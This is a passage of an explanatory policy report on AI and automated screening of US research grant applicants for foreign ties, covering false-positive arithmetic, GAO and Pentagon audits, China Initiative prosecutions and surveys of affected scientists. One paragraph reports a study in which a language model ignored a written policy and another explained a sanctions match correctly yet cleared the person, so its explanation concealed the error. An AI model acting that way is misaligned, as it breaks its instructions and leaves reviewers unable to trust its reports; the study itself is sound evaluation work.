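Even a fairly accurate tool can be wrong about most of the applicants it flags if few applicants have the ties it screens for. The figures in this calculation are hypothetical because no published test gives the error rates of a complete grant screening system.

Suppose 10,000 people apply and 100 of them have the kind of foreign tie the tool looks for. Suppose also that it catches 90 percent of those 100 and wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else.

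- It correctly flags 90 of the 100 applicants who have such a tie.
- It wrongly flags 495 of the other 9,900.
- Of its 585 flags, 90 are right, or about 15 percent.

The tool has classified almost 95 percent of all applicants correctly, but most of its flags are false positives.

The share of correct flags depends heavily on how common the ties are. If only 10 of the 10,000 applicants had one, fewer than 2 percent of the flags would be right. Catching more of the real ties barely helps. If 100 applicants had ties and the tool caught them all, only 17 percent of its flags would be right. Cutting the false positive rate, the share of applicants without ties who are flagged, from 5 percent to 1 percent would raise that figure to 48 percent, even if the tool caught no more ties than before. An agency choosing a tool should therefore ask about false positives first and be wary of a supplier who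 advertises only how many ties the tool finds.

The average also doesn't show which applicants are wrongly flagged. Suppose 1,000 of the 9,900 applicants without a tie have very common names, and the tool wrongly flags 30 percent of them but only 2.2 percent of the others. The total is still about 495 wrong flags, but 300 of them fall on the people with very common names, who make up about a tenth of the group.

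The usual remedy is to have a person or another program double-check a flag before anyone acts on it. The table shows two versions of this second check, again with invented rates.

| Stage | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right | Real ties missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First check only | 90 | 495 | 15% | 10 |
| Second check that keeps 90% of correct flags and clears 80% of wrong ones | 81 | 99 | 45% | 19 |
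| Stricter second check that keeps 70% of correct flags and clears 95% of wrong ones | 63 | 25 | 72% | 37 |

A second check makes the remaining flags much more reliable, but unless it is perfect, it also dismisses some real ties. It cannot recover the 10 real ties that the first check missed, because it reviews only flagged files. It helps only if it brings in new information. A second program that reads the same merged profile of the two Wei Zhangs will probably repeat the first one's mistake.

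In *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?*, Huyut (2026) tested a second check of this kind for banks. Huyut invented 12,200 customers, 1,200 of whom represented people on British or European sanctions lists, some with altered spellings or slightly wrong birth dates. A name search raised alerts, and three language models then reviewed the alerts under a written policy to clear the false ones.

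The language models saved work by sending between 0.6 and 17 innocent people per 1,000 customers on for investigation, while a simple rule that compared birth dates sent 24. But the models also cleared some people who really were on the lists. Huyut found that 21 of the invented customers had faulty birth dates. Without those customers, the rule missed none of the listed people whom the search had found, and the models missed between 1.6 and 2.2 percent. With them included, the models had seemed about as safe as the rule.

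Each model had its own weakness. One treated small differences in birth dates as proof that two people were different, though the policy prohibited this. Another often described the match correctly but then cleared the person anyway, so an analyst who read only its explanation would have seen nothing wrong. Huyut concluded that a fixed rule should compare the dates and that people should review a sample of the cases the models clear, because those cases contain the dangerous mistakes.

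The name search, which came before the language models, missed the most people. It found everyone whose name matched a list exactly, but only 69 percent of people with Arabic names in Turkish spelling, so the rest never reached the language models. Screening of Chinese, Russian or Iranian names could have a similar weakness if it starts with a search for one Latin spelling.

Huyut's second check resembles what a grant agency might do with flags, but it could use birth dates and ran on mid-sized models with reasoning switched off. Its results are better evidence of what can go wrong than of the error rates an agency should expect.

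The number of applicants affects how much a second screening program would help. The Pentagon, which is turning to automated vetting, oversees more than 27,000 academic research awards. DOT's two programs described earlier are far smaller. If DOT screened 500 people, it would get four or five correct flags and about 25 wrong ones at the rates in the first calculation. A few trained analysts could probably investigate all of these flags by hand, without a second screening program.

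## What federal audits have found about checks on applicants

Federal auditors have published several reports since 2024 on how agencies check research applicants. None covers DOT's AI screening, but their figures come from real applicants, unlike those from most of the software tests.

### What reviews of small firms turn up

The largest set of figures is in GAO's *Small Business Research Programs*, published on November 19, 2026. GAO examined how five agencies carried out the due diligence reviews that the law requires for SBIR and STTR applicants, and what those reviews found in fiscal 2024 and 2025. The five were the Air Force, the Department of Energy, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), NASA and the National Science Foundation, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Flag More Than 1,700 Possible Foreign Risks in Research* (2026). GAO chose them by the number of awards they made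 in fiscal 2024, which likely explains why DOT, with about a dozen first-phase awards a year, is not among them.

The agencies generally start with a standard form on which the firm discloses its foreign affiliations and financial support. They then check the form using analytical tools or counterintelligence reviews. GAO does not describe the analytical tools further in its summary, so they could be AI or ordinary database searches.

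The five agencies reviewed over 28,000 proposals and identified over 1,700 possible foreign risks. They also identified over 11,000 other risks, such as problems with patents or cybersecurity. One of the possible foreign risks was a researcher's current professorship in China, and another was a foreign business entity that a company had left out of its disclosures.

The 1,700 risks equal about 6 percent of the 28,000 proposals, but the share of proposals with a foreign risk could be lower because one proposal can raise several risks. For example, an agency could record three risks for one proposal if the firm's lead scientist teaches in China, its main investor is Chinese, and it leaves a Hong Kong subsidiary off the form. If affected proposals had two risks each on average, the 1,700 risks would come from about 850 proposals, or 3 percent.

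The 1,700 are not confirmed cases either. The professor in China may have disclosed the post, and the post may be harmless. After assessing the risk, an agency can make the award, attach conditions to it, or deny it, but GAO's summary gives no totals for these outcomes. All agencies together made more than 6,400 SBIR and STTR awards in fiscal 2024, and two years of awards at that pace would be less than half the number of proposals these five agencies vetted. Most of the firms therefore probably went unfunded anyway, so outsiders would struggle to estimate from award figures how many were denied on security grounds.

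The counts also depend on how each agency keeps its records, which range from automated systems to spreadsheets. If one agency logs every foreign investor and another logs only the worrying ones, their totals measure different things. The figures predate the April 2026 law that widened the checks, so later reviews may well produce more flags.

Two earlier reports in the series cover all the agencies that take part in the programs, including DOT. In November 2024, GAO found that the most common risks were employees' affiliations and ownership in countries of concern. GAO noted that the Environmental Protection Agency had not yet identified any risks. It did not say the same of DOT, which weakly suggests that DOT had found at least one.

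The same report describes a small firm whose form disclosed no foreign affiliations for its key staff. The agency's check found that the lead scientist had probably received money from a Chinese malign talent program, and the agency refused the award.

The other report, GAO's *Small Business Research Programs* (January 2026), has the same main title. GAO compared agencies' reviews with 12 best practices the Small Business Administration set in March 2023 and found that agencies had adopted only some of them. It made 25 recommendations to 10 agencies and one to the Small Business Administration, and the agencies agreed with them. Since 11 agencies run an SBIR program, DOT was probably one of the 10.

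### When GAO tried to match names itself

Congress wanted to know how much federal research money had gone to "foreign entities of concern" in fiscal years 2017 through 2022. The term covers terrorist organizations, people and companies under US sanctions, bodies under the control or jurisdiction of China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, and some others. For a report published in January 2024, GAO tried to find out by comparing lists of such entities with USAspending.gov, the public record of federal spending.

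The search for people and organizations on the Treasury Department's main sanctions list went as follows.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Search terms built from the list, including aliases | About 41,000 |
| Matches with names in the spending record | 8,125 |
| Name matches rated as relatively high-confidence | 1,084 |
| Likely matches after staff compared addresses | 1 |
| Likely matches that had received federal money in the six years | 0 |

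Of more than a thousand matches that looked good on the name alone, only one remained after people checked the addresses. Hardly any recipients of federal money are under sanctions, so most name matches were bound to be coincidences.

Some of the rejected matches could still have been real. According to Treasury officials, sanctioned groups often hide their locations, so a different address doesn't prove that two records refer to different entities. GAO also dropped search terms of fewer than seven characters, presumably because short names match too many records, but this would exclude common names such as "Li Wei". GAO concluded that it couldn't say definitively whether such entities had received research money.

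The underlying problem is that the databases lack common identifiers. The State Department's list of terrorist organizations gives only names. Some entries on the sanctions list have dozens of aliases, partly because officials transliterate names from Cyrillic or Arabic in several ways. USAspending.gov omits birth dates and passport numbers for privacy reasons. Awards also go mostly to institutions, while many listed names belong to individuals.

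An agency's own reviewers are better able to check applicants than GAO was, since they can use the addresses, phone numbers and employment details in an application. But even they have difficulty determining who owns a company. The agencies that GAO studied (the Pentagon, the Energy Department, NASA, NIH and the National Science Foundation) had no list of companies controlled by the four countries. Two of them combined intelligence with commercial business software to look for foreign owners, but did not share the results with the others. Energy officials wanted guidance on how large a foreign stake makes a company foreign, and gave 25 percent as an example. GAO recommended that the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy help agencies share what they know, and the office agreed.

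GAO found $26 million in research awards made directly to organizations in China over the six years, and $1.5 million to organizations in Russia. The largest share of the Chinese money came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, mainly for influenza research. The US government had created these foreign ties deliberately. GAO also found that NASA had wrongly recorded $710 million in payments to the Russian space agency as research, when most of the money paid for space transportation. A program that searched the spending record for research ties to Russia would have found these misrecorded payments first.

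For its university centers, DOT said in December 2025 that it would check applicants in two federal databases, SAM and FAPIIS. But officials at the General Services Administration, which manages SAM, told GAO that the government had shut FAPIIS down in 2022 and moved its contents into SAM. DOT's check therefore appears to cover only one database. Federal regulations still referred to FAPIIS when GAO issued its report.

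### Safeguards against discrimination

From April 2024 to January 2026, GAO examined how the same five agencies comply with the ban on targeting researchers by race, ethnicity or national origin. It reviewed their documents, interviewed officials, universities and civil society groups, and analyzed NIH's case data. It identified five safeguards that could help prevent discrimination.

| Safeguard | Which agencies had it |
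|---|---|
| Written, public procedures | NIH fully; the other four in part |
| Demographic data to check for unequal treatment | NIH only |
| More than one level of review | All five |
| Staff training on discrimination | The National Science Foundation; the Pentagon and the Energy Department were developing it |
| Public commitment by the agency's leaders | Three of the five |

No agency had assessed whether its safeguards worked. The Pentagon and the Energy Department also had no final procedure for handling suspected violations, although GAO had recommended one in December 2020. NASA and the National Science Foundation had not documented how they mitigate risks, and officials at the foundation said they handled mitigation ad hoc. The NASA office responsible for the work closed in April 2025.

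GAO made seven recommendations, asking all five agencies to assess their safeguards and asking NASA and the National Science Foundation to document how they mitigate risks. NASA and NIH agreed, the National Science Foundation said it would consider the recommendation, and the Pentagon did not comment. The Energy Department disagreed, saying it had designed its process to be nondiscriminatory. That answer is weak, because a process can treat groups differently even if nobody designed it to, and only an assessment would reveal that. This applies especially to software, given the evidence that matching errors disproportionately affect people with Asian surnames.

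NIH was the only agency with data that GAO could test. Asian researchers faced a larger share of the allegations than any other racial group, and they were involved in a larger share of the cases concerning China than of those concerning other countries. But GAO found no statistically significant difference between racial groups in the share of cases that ended in a serious violation.

If NIH had pursued Asian researchers on weaker evidence than others, fewer of those cases would probably have held up, so the result is some evidence against bias in the outcomes. It is less informative about who comes under suspicion, because the data include only people who faced an allegation. If colleagues or police overlooked similar conduct by other researchers, those researchers would be missing. NIH also records race and ethnicity but not national origin, which the law protects too.

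The other four agencies had no plans to collect such data. They cited costs, legal obstacles and likely unease among researchers, and GAO noted that a 2025 executive order may limit this kind of analysis. Without demographic data, an agency that adopts AI screening would have difficulty telling whether the screening wrongly flags some groups more often than others.

### The Pentagon: two overseers and 27,000 awards

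The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of DoD Policies and Procedures to Protect National Security Academic Research* (2025) gives the clearest account of why an agency might turn to software to check applicants. The office, the Pentagon's internal watchdog, completed the classified report on May 14, 2025. A redacted version later became available after Defense News requested it under open records rules.

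The watchdog found that two staff members were too few to vet more than 27,000 academic research awards for ties to adversaries, C4ISRNET reported. Researchers' disclosures went unchecked, and the Pentagon had not asked for more staff to review them. If the two had split the awards and worked on nothing else for a year, at 2,000 hours each, they would have had about nine minutes per award.

The inspector general also found that about 80 percent of the Air Force funding transactions it sampled lacked documents that can reveal problematic relationships. The Air Force and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funds high-risk military technology, admitted that they had skipped a required annual check of whether researchers named in progress reports were in banned talent programs.

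The inspector general concluded that the agencies "could be at an increased risk" of foreign influence. This finding concerns paperwork and staffing and does not establish that foreign governments obtained anything from the unchecked projects. The 80 percent figure applies only to the Air Force sample.

When C4ISRNET asked whether the Pentagon would hire more staff, an official pointed instead to a January 2026 directive on research security. The directive orders the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office to identify tools for automated vetting and continuous monitoring, and to create a common database of research grants. The Department of War's press release on the directive, *The War Department Strengthens Measures to Protect DOW‑Funded Research*, promises to develop such tools "where practicable". It also announces a shared repository of risk reviews, more annual spot checks of awards,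 standard reporting of foreign support, and more training for security staff. The Pentagon has therefore committed to automation, but neither document proves that a tool is already in use.

Automation would not solve every problem the inspector general found, because software can't compare a disclosure with public records if the disclosure is missing from the file. The standard reporting and the shared database are more likely to fix missing disclosures, and they would be useful even if the Pentagon never bought a vetting tool.

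Under the directive, the Pentagon will also spend a year assessing what harm certain research transactions may have done. Some of these are cases that the House China committee flagged partly with AI tools. The committee's use of those tools preceded its errors about a Wuhan laboratory and a transistor paper. The Pentagon will have people examine some leads that software helped to produce, which could be a useful trial if it publishes how many prove correct.

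### How much should software decide?

The workload is the best reason to automate these checks. Suppose each of the 27,000 awards names three researchers, and a proper check takes an hour per person. That would take 81,000 hours, or about 40 full-time staff for a year. Checks also have to be repeated, because researchers take new posts during a grant and governments add organizations to their lists. Computers can easily do this continuous monitoring, which people find tedious.

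Another reason to use software is that few grant officers can read the Chinese or Persian web pages where the evidence may be. Software can also apply a rule, such as the Pentagon's five-year window for past foreign ties, the same way to every file. GAO's findings suggest that agencies' human reviewers often have no written rules to apply.

Automated checks could be fairer in one respect. NASA and NIH investigate only when someone reports or suspects a problem, so a researcher's chance of being reviewed depends partly on whether colleagues or investigators find them suspicious. A program that checks everyone removes that first human choice, though it may make its own errors.

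David Cattler, a former head of the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which screens people for security clearances, accepts much of this. He told C4ISRNET that reviewers face a flood of alerts, often duplicates, and that automation helps them see which ones matter. But he regards the tools as "decision support" for human analysts, who have to judge context and intent.

Jeffrey Stoff, a Chinese linguist who spent 18 years as an intelligence analyst, would give software a smaller role. He recommends it for simple, laborious tasks, such as comparing the foreign organizations on a disclosure form with a blacklist. People would still have to inspect the results, because some harmful ties leave no machine-readable trace. He also thinks the Pentagon needs more experts in language, culture and the details of research restrictions.

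Toby Smith of the Association of American Universities warns that AI systems trained on publication and affiliation records can reproduce investigators' past mistakes. Investigators have treated co-authorship as proof that two people worked together directly or shared data, and have mistaken old ties for current ones. This limits the argument that AI screening is better because it is consistent, since a tool with a bad rule will apply it consistently to thousands of people.

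Secrecy makes such a rule harder to find. Gisela Perez Kusakawa, executive director of the Asian-American Scholar Forum, complained that the Pentagon had not explained what data its tools will collect, use and share, which adds to fears of ethnic profiling. The Pentagon replied that it does not normally disclose the criteria or weights in its threat assessments, whether people or machines carry them out. Applicants who knew the criteria could tailor their disclosures, but the Pentagon already publishes the matrix its reviewers use to grade foreign ties, so it could presumably also reveal which kinds of records a tool searches.

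None of these critics wants to ban the software. The disagreement is about how much human review must follow a flag, which depends on how many flags there are. If a tool flagged 6 percent of the 27,000 awards, two analysts would have about two and a half hours a year for each flag. If it flagged 20 percent, they would have about 45 minutes and would be more tempted to accept the software's result. An agency that buys a tool to avoid hiring analysts may therefore have too few people to give each flag more than a nominal review.

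### How often flags prove right

None of these audits reports what share of an agency's screening flags turned out to be correct. The closest figure comes from another report on NIH, which GAO released on October 16, 2026. From 2017 through 2025, NIH received 697 allegations of potential foreign interference. It found disclosure violations in 264 of these cases, or 38 percent. NIH or the researcher's institution took action in 223 of those, for example by barring someone from working on an award.

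A screening tool would probably have a lower success rate, because the 697 allegations concerned people someone already had reason to suspect, while the tool would scan all applicants, most of whom have nothing to hide. A disclosure violation may also be much less serious than theft.

The NIH figure also doesn't count violations that nobody reported. Unless it receives an allegation, NIH generally does not check disclosures against outside sources beyond those required for its risk assessment before an award. It also does not require researchers to disclose all their past affiliations. GAO pointed out that foreign interference often involves ties that researchers have concealed, so a system that relies on self-reporting is least likely to catch the most dangerous cases. This is a good reason to check more applicants, but it doesn't show that AI would check them well.

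An agency could measure both kinds of error with few new procedures. It could track false positives by recording what analysts concluded about each flag, and estimate missed ties by having people recheck a sample of cleared applicants, as Huyut recommended for banks. The Pentagon could use its annual spot checks to estimate missed ties if it picks the awards at random and includes some that its tools have passed.

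DOT's small-business program might produce only a handful of flags in each round, too few to calculate a reliable error rate. DOT could pool several years of results or share data with larger agencies that use the same software.

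## What past investigations and surveys show about the effect on researchers

Most of the evidence on how investigations affect researchers, and colleagues who only hear about them, comes from two federal campaigns that took off in 2018, one at the Justice Department and the other at the National Institutes of Health (NIH). People rather than AI led both campaigns, and neither involved DOT. Audits count flags and violations but provide little evidence of these effects.

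### The China Initiative

The Justice Department launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to counter economic espionage, hacking and the theft of trade secrets. In December 2021, MIT Technology Review counted at least 150 defendants in 77 cases and found that about three-quarters of the cases had not led to a conviction, according to The Daily Northwestern (2025). That share includes cases that were still open, so it is not a failure rate. Three of the four professors discussed below were still awaiting trial when the count came out.

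By then the department had shifted from espionage toward "research integrity" cases. Thomas (2022) noted that the usual allegation in these cases was that an academic had not reported a foreign affiliation. Outcomes varied widely.

Charles Lieber, who chaired Harvard's chemistry department, concealed his ties to the Thousand Talents Plan, a Chinese state recruitment program. In 2012 he signed a three-year contract under the program with Wuhan University of Technology. It offered up to $50,000 a month, up to $150,000 for living expenses and more than $1.5 million for a laboratory, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Harvard University Professor Convicted of Making False Statements and Tax Offenses*. In 2018 Lieber told federal agents that nobody had asked him to join the program. The case against him succeeded because the evidence included a contract, a salary and a Chinese bank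 account. In December 2021 a jury convicted him on six counts of making false statements, filing false tax returns and failing to report the account. None of the counts was for stealing research. The judge sentenced him to the two days he had already served, six months of home confinement, a $50,000 fine and $33,600 in restitution, according to the IRS's *Former Harvard University professor sentenced for lying about his affiliation* (2023).

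In January 2021, prosecutors accused Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, of leaving China-related affiliations off an Energy Department grant application, as the National Academies' *Gang Chen* (2022) recounts. His laboratory closed and his research group dispersed, though he never went to trial. A year after the accusation, prosecutors told the court that the government could "no longer meet its burden of proof at trial", according to Arnold & Porter's *Uncertain Future for China Initiative After It Closes Two Cases* (2022). News reports at the time said prosecutors changed their position because an Energy Department official had told them that Chen did not have to list those affiliations.

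Prosecutors charged Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, with hiding a post at Beijing University of Technology from NASA, which by law may not fund joint work with Chinese institutions. The jury deadlocked in June 2021, and the judge acquitted Hu on every count that September because prosecutors had not shown that he meant to defraud NASA or knew how broadly NASA interpreted the restriction.

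Franklin Tao, a chemical engineer at the University of Kansas, did not tell his university about a post at Fuzhou University. A jury convicted him in April 2022 of three counts of wire fraud and one of making a false statement. The judge threw out the fraud verdicts because the agencies had received the research they paid for. In July 2024 an appeals court reversed the remaining conviction because the government had not proved that the statement mattered to any funding decision.

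The cases against Chen, Hu and Tao failed on whether the form required an answer, whether the omission was deliberate and whether it affected a grant. A tool that compares disclosures with public records might have flagged all three researchers for an affiliation missing from a form. But answering those three questions would have required the form's instructions, the agency's view of them and the researcher's explanation.

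The Los Angeles Times' *Why Trump's anti-spy 'China Initiative' is unraveling* (2021) reported that seven of the China Initiative's prosecutions had failed by September 2021. Michael German, a former FBI agent, blamed pressure on investigators to produce indictments that matched the political rhetoric about China. Axios' *DOJ's China Initiative under scrutiny as cases fall apart* (2022) reported that some of the guilty verdicts involved clear economic espionage and others seemingly minor administrative lapses. Emily Weinstein, an analyst at Georgetown University, wanted the Justice Department to separate the two kinds of case.

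The Justice Department ended its China Initiative in February 2022. In *Countering Nation-State Threats* (2022), Matthew Olsen, then head of its National Security Division, said that "genuine national security concerns" had driven the department's actions. But he conceded that grouping cases under a China label had created a harmful perception that the department held people with ties to China to a different standard. He said that before bringing research cases, his division would now weigh intent, the importance of any false statement, and the connection to national or economic security. He also said that voluntary corrections would count against prosecution, and that funding agencies had primary responsibility for research security.

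### The NIH inquiries

When NIH suspects that a scientist has hidden a foreign tie, it contacts the university or hospital that holds the grant. By June 12, 2026, NIH had received allegations about 721 scientists and contacted institutions about 273 of them, according to *Brief Summary of NIH Foreign Interference Cases* (Valdez, Runko and colleagues, 2026).

NIH found at least one serious violation, such as an undisclosed grant, talent program award or company stake, in 236 of the 273 cases (86 percent). It found none in 10 cases, and 26 reviews were still open. GAO calculated a much lower rate, 38 percent, mostly because it divided by all allegations, including those that NIH never took to an institution.

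Of the 273 scientists, 122 resigned or lost their jobs, and institutions removed another 57 from NIH grants. Only three, including Lieber, had criminal convictions. The government secured $39.6 million in repayments across 55 cases, usually without going to court. Outsiders therefore cannot check most of NIH's findings the way trials tested the evidence against Hu and Tao.

Valdez and colleagues also break down the results by how each case began. The percentages below are shares of the cases in each row.

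| Origin of the case | Cases | Serious violation | Undisclosed talent program award | Resigned or lost job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency staff found discrepancies between grant documents and published material | 135 | 81% | 37% | 35% |
| Self-disclosure | 85 | 88% | 48% | 54% |
| FBI | 53 | 96% | 92% | 55% |

The staff comparisons resemble what a screening tool would do, and they uncovered many real violations. But the 81 percent covers only discrepancies that staff thought worth raising with an institution, so a tool that flagged every discrepancy would be right less often. The FBI's cases almost always involved talent programs, perhaps because the bureau could get contracts that NIH staff could not find in publications, or because it went looking for members of those programs.

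About three-quarters of the 273 scientists were Asian, and China was the country of concern in 89 percent of cases. Valdez and colleagues attribute the racial imbalance to the Chinese government's recruiting efforts. That explanation is plausible, but neither it nor GAO's analysis of NIH's case data establishes whether Asian scientists were more likely than others to come under suspicion for the same conduct.

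NIH's evidence of harm concerns its own grants more than theft, but this harm costs taxpayers money even when no secrets leave the country. *Foreign Interference in National Institutes of Health Funding and Grant Making Processes* (Lauer, 2021) reports that undisclosed foreign support led NIH to make ill-informed funding decisions and sometimes to pay for duplicate projects. Testimony published by HHS (2024), NIH's parent department, lists overlapping budgets, overcommitted scientists and hidden financial conflicts among the reasons for contacting institutions.

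New cases have become much less common. NIH contacted institutions about 158 scientists in 2018 and 2019, but only 115 in the six and a half years since.

### What Chinese-American scientists reported

The best-known survey of the wider effects comes from the Asian American Scholar Forum, a nonprofit formed in response to Chen's arrest. It polled faculty online between December 2021 and March 2022, using a questionnaire designed by Xie, Lin and colleagues (2022). *Caught in the Crossfire*, their paper published in the journal PNAS in 2023, analyzes answers from 1,304 Chinese-American researchers at US universities.

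Of the respondents who had held federal grants, 45 percent had considered no longer applying for them. Among those who wanted to avoid federal grants, 84 percent feared legal liability for mistakes on forms and disclosures, and 66 percent worried that their work with Chinese colleagues would put them under suspicion. Overall, 61 percent of respondents had thought about leaving the US, although 89 percent wanted to contribute to American leadership in science.

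Fifty-one percent of respondents felt unsafe as academic researchers, and 21 percent were unsure. The most quoted result, that 72 percent did not feel safe, combines these two groups, so 51 percent is the better figure.

The forum asked its members and 11 professional associations to forward the survey, so nobody knows how many people received it or what share replied. Scientists upset by the investigations were probably more likely to answer, and respondents knew what the survey was for. Xie and colleagues warn that both biases would exaggerate the harm.

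Two surveys from 2021 had results similar to the forum's, which suggests that the forum did not simply hear from an unusually angry minority. None of the surveys used a representative sample, however. A University of Michigan team invited 927 members of Asian and Chinese faculty associations at five universities, and 32 percent responded. Of these, 59 percent did not feel safe and 28 percent had considered avoiding federal grants, compared with 34 percent of everyone in the forum's main sample. A University of Arizona survey found that 51 percent of Chinese scientists feared US government surveillance, but its overall response rate was only 6.8 percent.

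The forum's survey also cannot isolate the effect of investigations. About two-thirds of those who felt unsafe blamed government investigations, but almost as many blamed anti-Asian violence, a prominent concern during the pandemic. Respondents who considered boycotting federal grants also may not have done so. Xie and colleagues cite a 28 percent fall in applications to the National Science Foundation from Asian American scientists between 2011 and 2020, compared with 17 percent overall. But that period began seven years before the China Initiative, so some of the fall must have other causes.

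Engineers and computer scientists were more likely than mathematicians and physical scientists to consider avoiding federal grants, which is relevant to DOT because much transportation research is engineering. About 42 percent of respondents had received a routine disclosure inquiry from their university in the previous two years. After Xie and colleagues adjusted for respondents' fears and other characteristics, these respondents were no more likely than others to consider avoiding grants. This weakly suggests that a routine inquiry does less damage than a public arrest. However, if the inquiries themselves made people afraid, the adjustment would hide part of their effect.

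### What happened to research output

*The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) measured scientists' behavior rather than their feelings. It compared 35,140 US life scientists who had published with a co-author in China between 2010 and 2014 with 78,086 who had worked with co-authors in other foreign countries but not in China.

They then compared how each group's output changed after August 2018, when the director of NIH wrote to universities about foreign influence. This method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change in the group with ties to China. It removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, and it assumes that the groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, as they did before 2019.

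Scientists with past co-authors in China published 2.1 percent fewer biomedical papers than expected from the comparison. They had averaged about six a year, so this amounts to one fewer paper per scientist every eight years. Citations to their biomedical papers fell 10.1 percent.

Jia and colleagues could not tell whether citations fell because the papers were weaker or because other scientists had become less willing to cite them. A scientist who stops working with colleagues in China may also lose readers there, which would reduce citations even if the research were just as good.

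COVID-19 is the main alternative explanation, because China's pandemic restrictions could have hurt scientists with partners there the most. But the gap opened in 2019, before the pandemic, and leaving out papers on COVID-19 did not change the result. The decline was also larger in fields that depend more on NIH money, as expected if the inquiries caused it. It was larger in fields with more US–China collaboration too, but the pandemic could explain that just as well.

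The study cannot separate the effects of the NIH inquiries from those of the China Initiative, which began three months after the director's letter, or from those of the general decline in US–China relations. It is therefore better evidence about the effects of US–China tensions as a whole than about those of any one program.

Whatever the exact cause of the decline, most of the scientists affected were not themselves under investigation. NIH contacted institutions about fewer than 300 people, and the decline was no larger at universities with publicly reported investigations than at others. The 12 scientists Jia and colleagues interviewed gave several reasons. Two had lost NIH funding for several years, but others had turned down projects in China because they feared that any reporting mistake would bring scrutiny. Some felt they had to choose between US grants and Chinese colleagues.

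Overall, Asian scientists with Chinese co-authors fared about the same as others, but citations to their NIH-funded papers fell by roughly 7 percentage points more.

### Departures and collaboration

Xie and colleagues also tracked scientists with Chinese surnames who started their careers in the US. They counted someone as leaving when their papers stopped listing a US institution and began listing a Chinese one. Across all fields, the number leaving each year rose from 715 in 2015 to 1,062 in 2018 and 1,490 in 2021.

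They write that the trend accelerated after 2018, but their totals give only modest support for this. Departures rose by 49 percent in the three years before the China Initiative and by 40 percent in the three years after. Growth was slow in 2019 and 2020, then jumped in 2021, possibly because the pandemic had delayed some moves. The count may also include people who already had posts in both countries and stopped listing the American one. China's rising research budgets were attracting scientists long before 2018, and these figures cannot show how many left because of investigations.

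There is less evidence on more recent departures. *China lures away at least 105 American scientific minds* (2026), which draws on a New York Post analysis, counts 105 departures since 2024. That is a small fraction of the annual totals in Xie and colleagues' data, so the count probably covers only prominent scientists and cannot show whether departures are rising or falling.

The share of NIH-funded papers with a co-author abroad rose from 30.1 percent in 2014 to 34.1 percent in 2018, then fell to 31.9 percent in 2023, according to *International Research Collaboration Supported by the U.S. National Institutes of Health*. The decline coincides with the investigations, but the figures cover all foreign countries and include the pandemic. *Bimodal Bias against Chinese Scientists in the American Academy* (2026) attributes a slowdown in US–China research exchange since 2019 to government policies,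 but relies on earlier studies for the claim.

### Losses that the studies would miss

Supporters of tougher checks can fairly reply that all these studies measure only the harm scrutiny does. A researcher who secretly sends unpublished data abroad can keep publishing as before, so the theft would not appear in counts of papers or citations. If scrutiny prevented a harmful project, Jia and colleagues' method would count the project's unwritten papers as a loss to science.

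Some losses are well documented. Yu Zhou and Li Chen, a married couple, worked in research laboratories at Nationwide Children's Hospital in Ohio and stole trade secrets that they used for a business in China. *'Lack of moral character'* (Razdan, 2026) reported that they lost their US citizenship in 2026. Olsen gave other examples in his 2022 speech, including semiconductor technology and seeds that a company had spent years developing for pharmaceutical use.

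The largest recent cases concern companies. In November 2026, a jury convicted Huawei, the Chinese technology company, of conspiring to steal trade secrets, along with fraud and sanctions offenses (Frank, 2026, *Huawei convicted in US as Chinese tech giant emerges as Nvidia rival*). The jury acquitted it of racketeering, and Huawei plans to appeal. Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, stole trade secrets about AI, but in August 2026 a judge overturned his economic espionage convictions for lack of evidence that he knew or intended that the theft would benefit the Chinese government (*Federal Judge Reverses Ex-Google Engineer's Conviction in AI Trade Secrets Case*, 2026).

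These cases show that theft happens, but not that screening grant applicants would prevent much of it. Huawei and Ding took technology from companies. The Ohio couple's case better supports screening, because a search of Chinese business records might have revealed their company. Undetected theft leaves no trace, but that is also a reason for caution about its scale, because missing evidence can't show that the losses are large.

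Another limit is that an agency that screens applicants can withhold its own money but cannot stop a scientist from moving abroad, as Lieber did. He now directs a state-funded institute in Shenzhen that develops electronics for the human brain and has chip-making equipment and access to a primate research center, according to a Reuters report carried by Malay Mail (2026). Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, called him "Exhibit A" for the inadequacy of US legal tools. Investigators caught Lieber's concealment and a court punished him for it, but he could still take three decades of expertise to China.

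### How far this applies to AI screening

Human-led investigations are an imperfect guide to AI screening before an award. None of these studies followed applicants through pre-award checks by people or software, and none included DOT's applicants as a group.

In some ways, screening should frighten researchers less than prosecution did. An agency that finds a discrepancy before it pays can ask for an explanation, and the usual worst outcome is a lost grant, whereas Lieber, Chen, Hu and Tao all faced possible prison sentences. The rules are also clearer than when those four filled in their forms, because there are now common disclosure forms and a legal definition of malign talent programs. These should prevent some disputes about what applicants had to report.

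In other ways, AI screening could frighten researchers more. NIH took 273 cases to institutions in more than eight years, while a screening tool can check every applicant in every round. Software is also good at finding small discrepancies between a form and other records, and the scientists in Xie and colleagues' survey feared mistakes on forms most. Honest applicants have more reason to stay away if an agency treats each discrepancy as a possible deception, but the effect may be much smaller if it treats most of them as errors to correct.

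## The rules on such screening, and what a flagged applicant can do

Suppose Wei Zhang, the hypothetical engineer with a namesake at a Chinese military university, joins a university consortium's application to run one of DOT's University Transportation Centers. Screening software again merges the two people's records and treats Zhang's visiting post, which ended in 2019, as current. This time a busy analyst accepts the profile. DOT has wide discretion to reject the application, and most of Zhang's protections help only if Zhang learns of the flag.

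### DOT's power to refuse

The university center grants are discretionary. *One Bad NOFO?*, a 2025 paper on AI governance in federal grantmaking, describes discretionary grants as those whose recipients the agency has authority to select. No university is entitled to one. In the latest round, the U.S. Department of Transportation told applicants that the Secretary's selections would be final and that reviewers would judge each application as a whole, without numerical weights. A losing university would therefore struggle to prove that it was rejected because of a security flag rather than the quality of its proposal.

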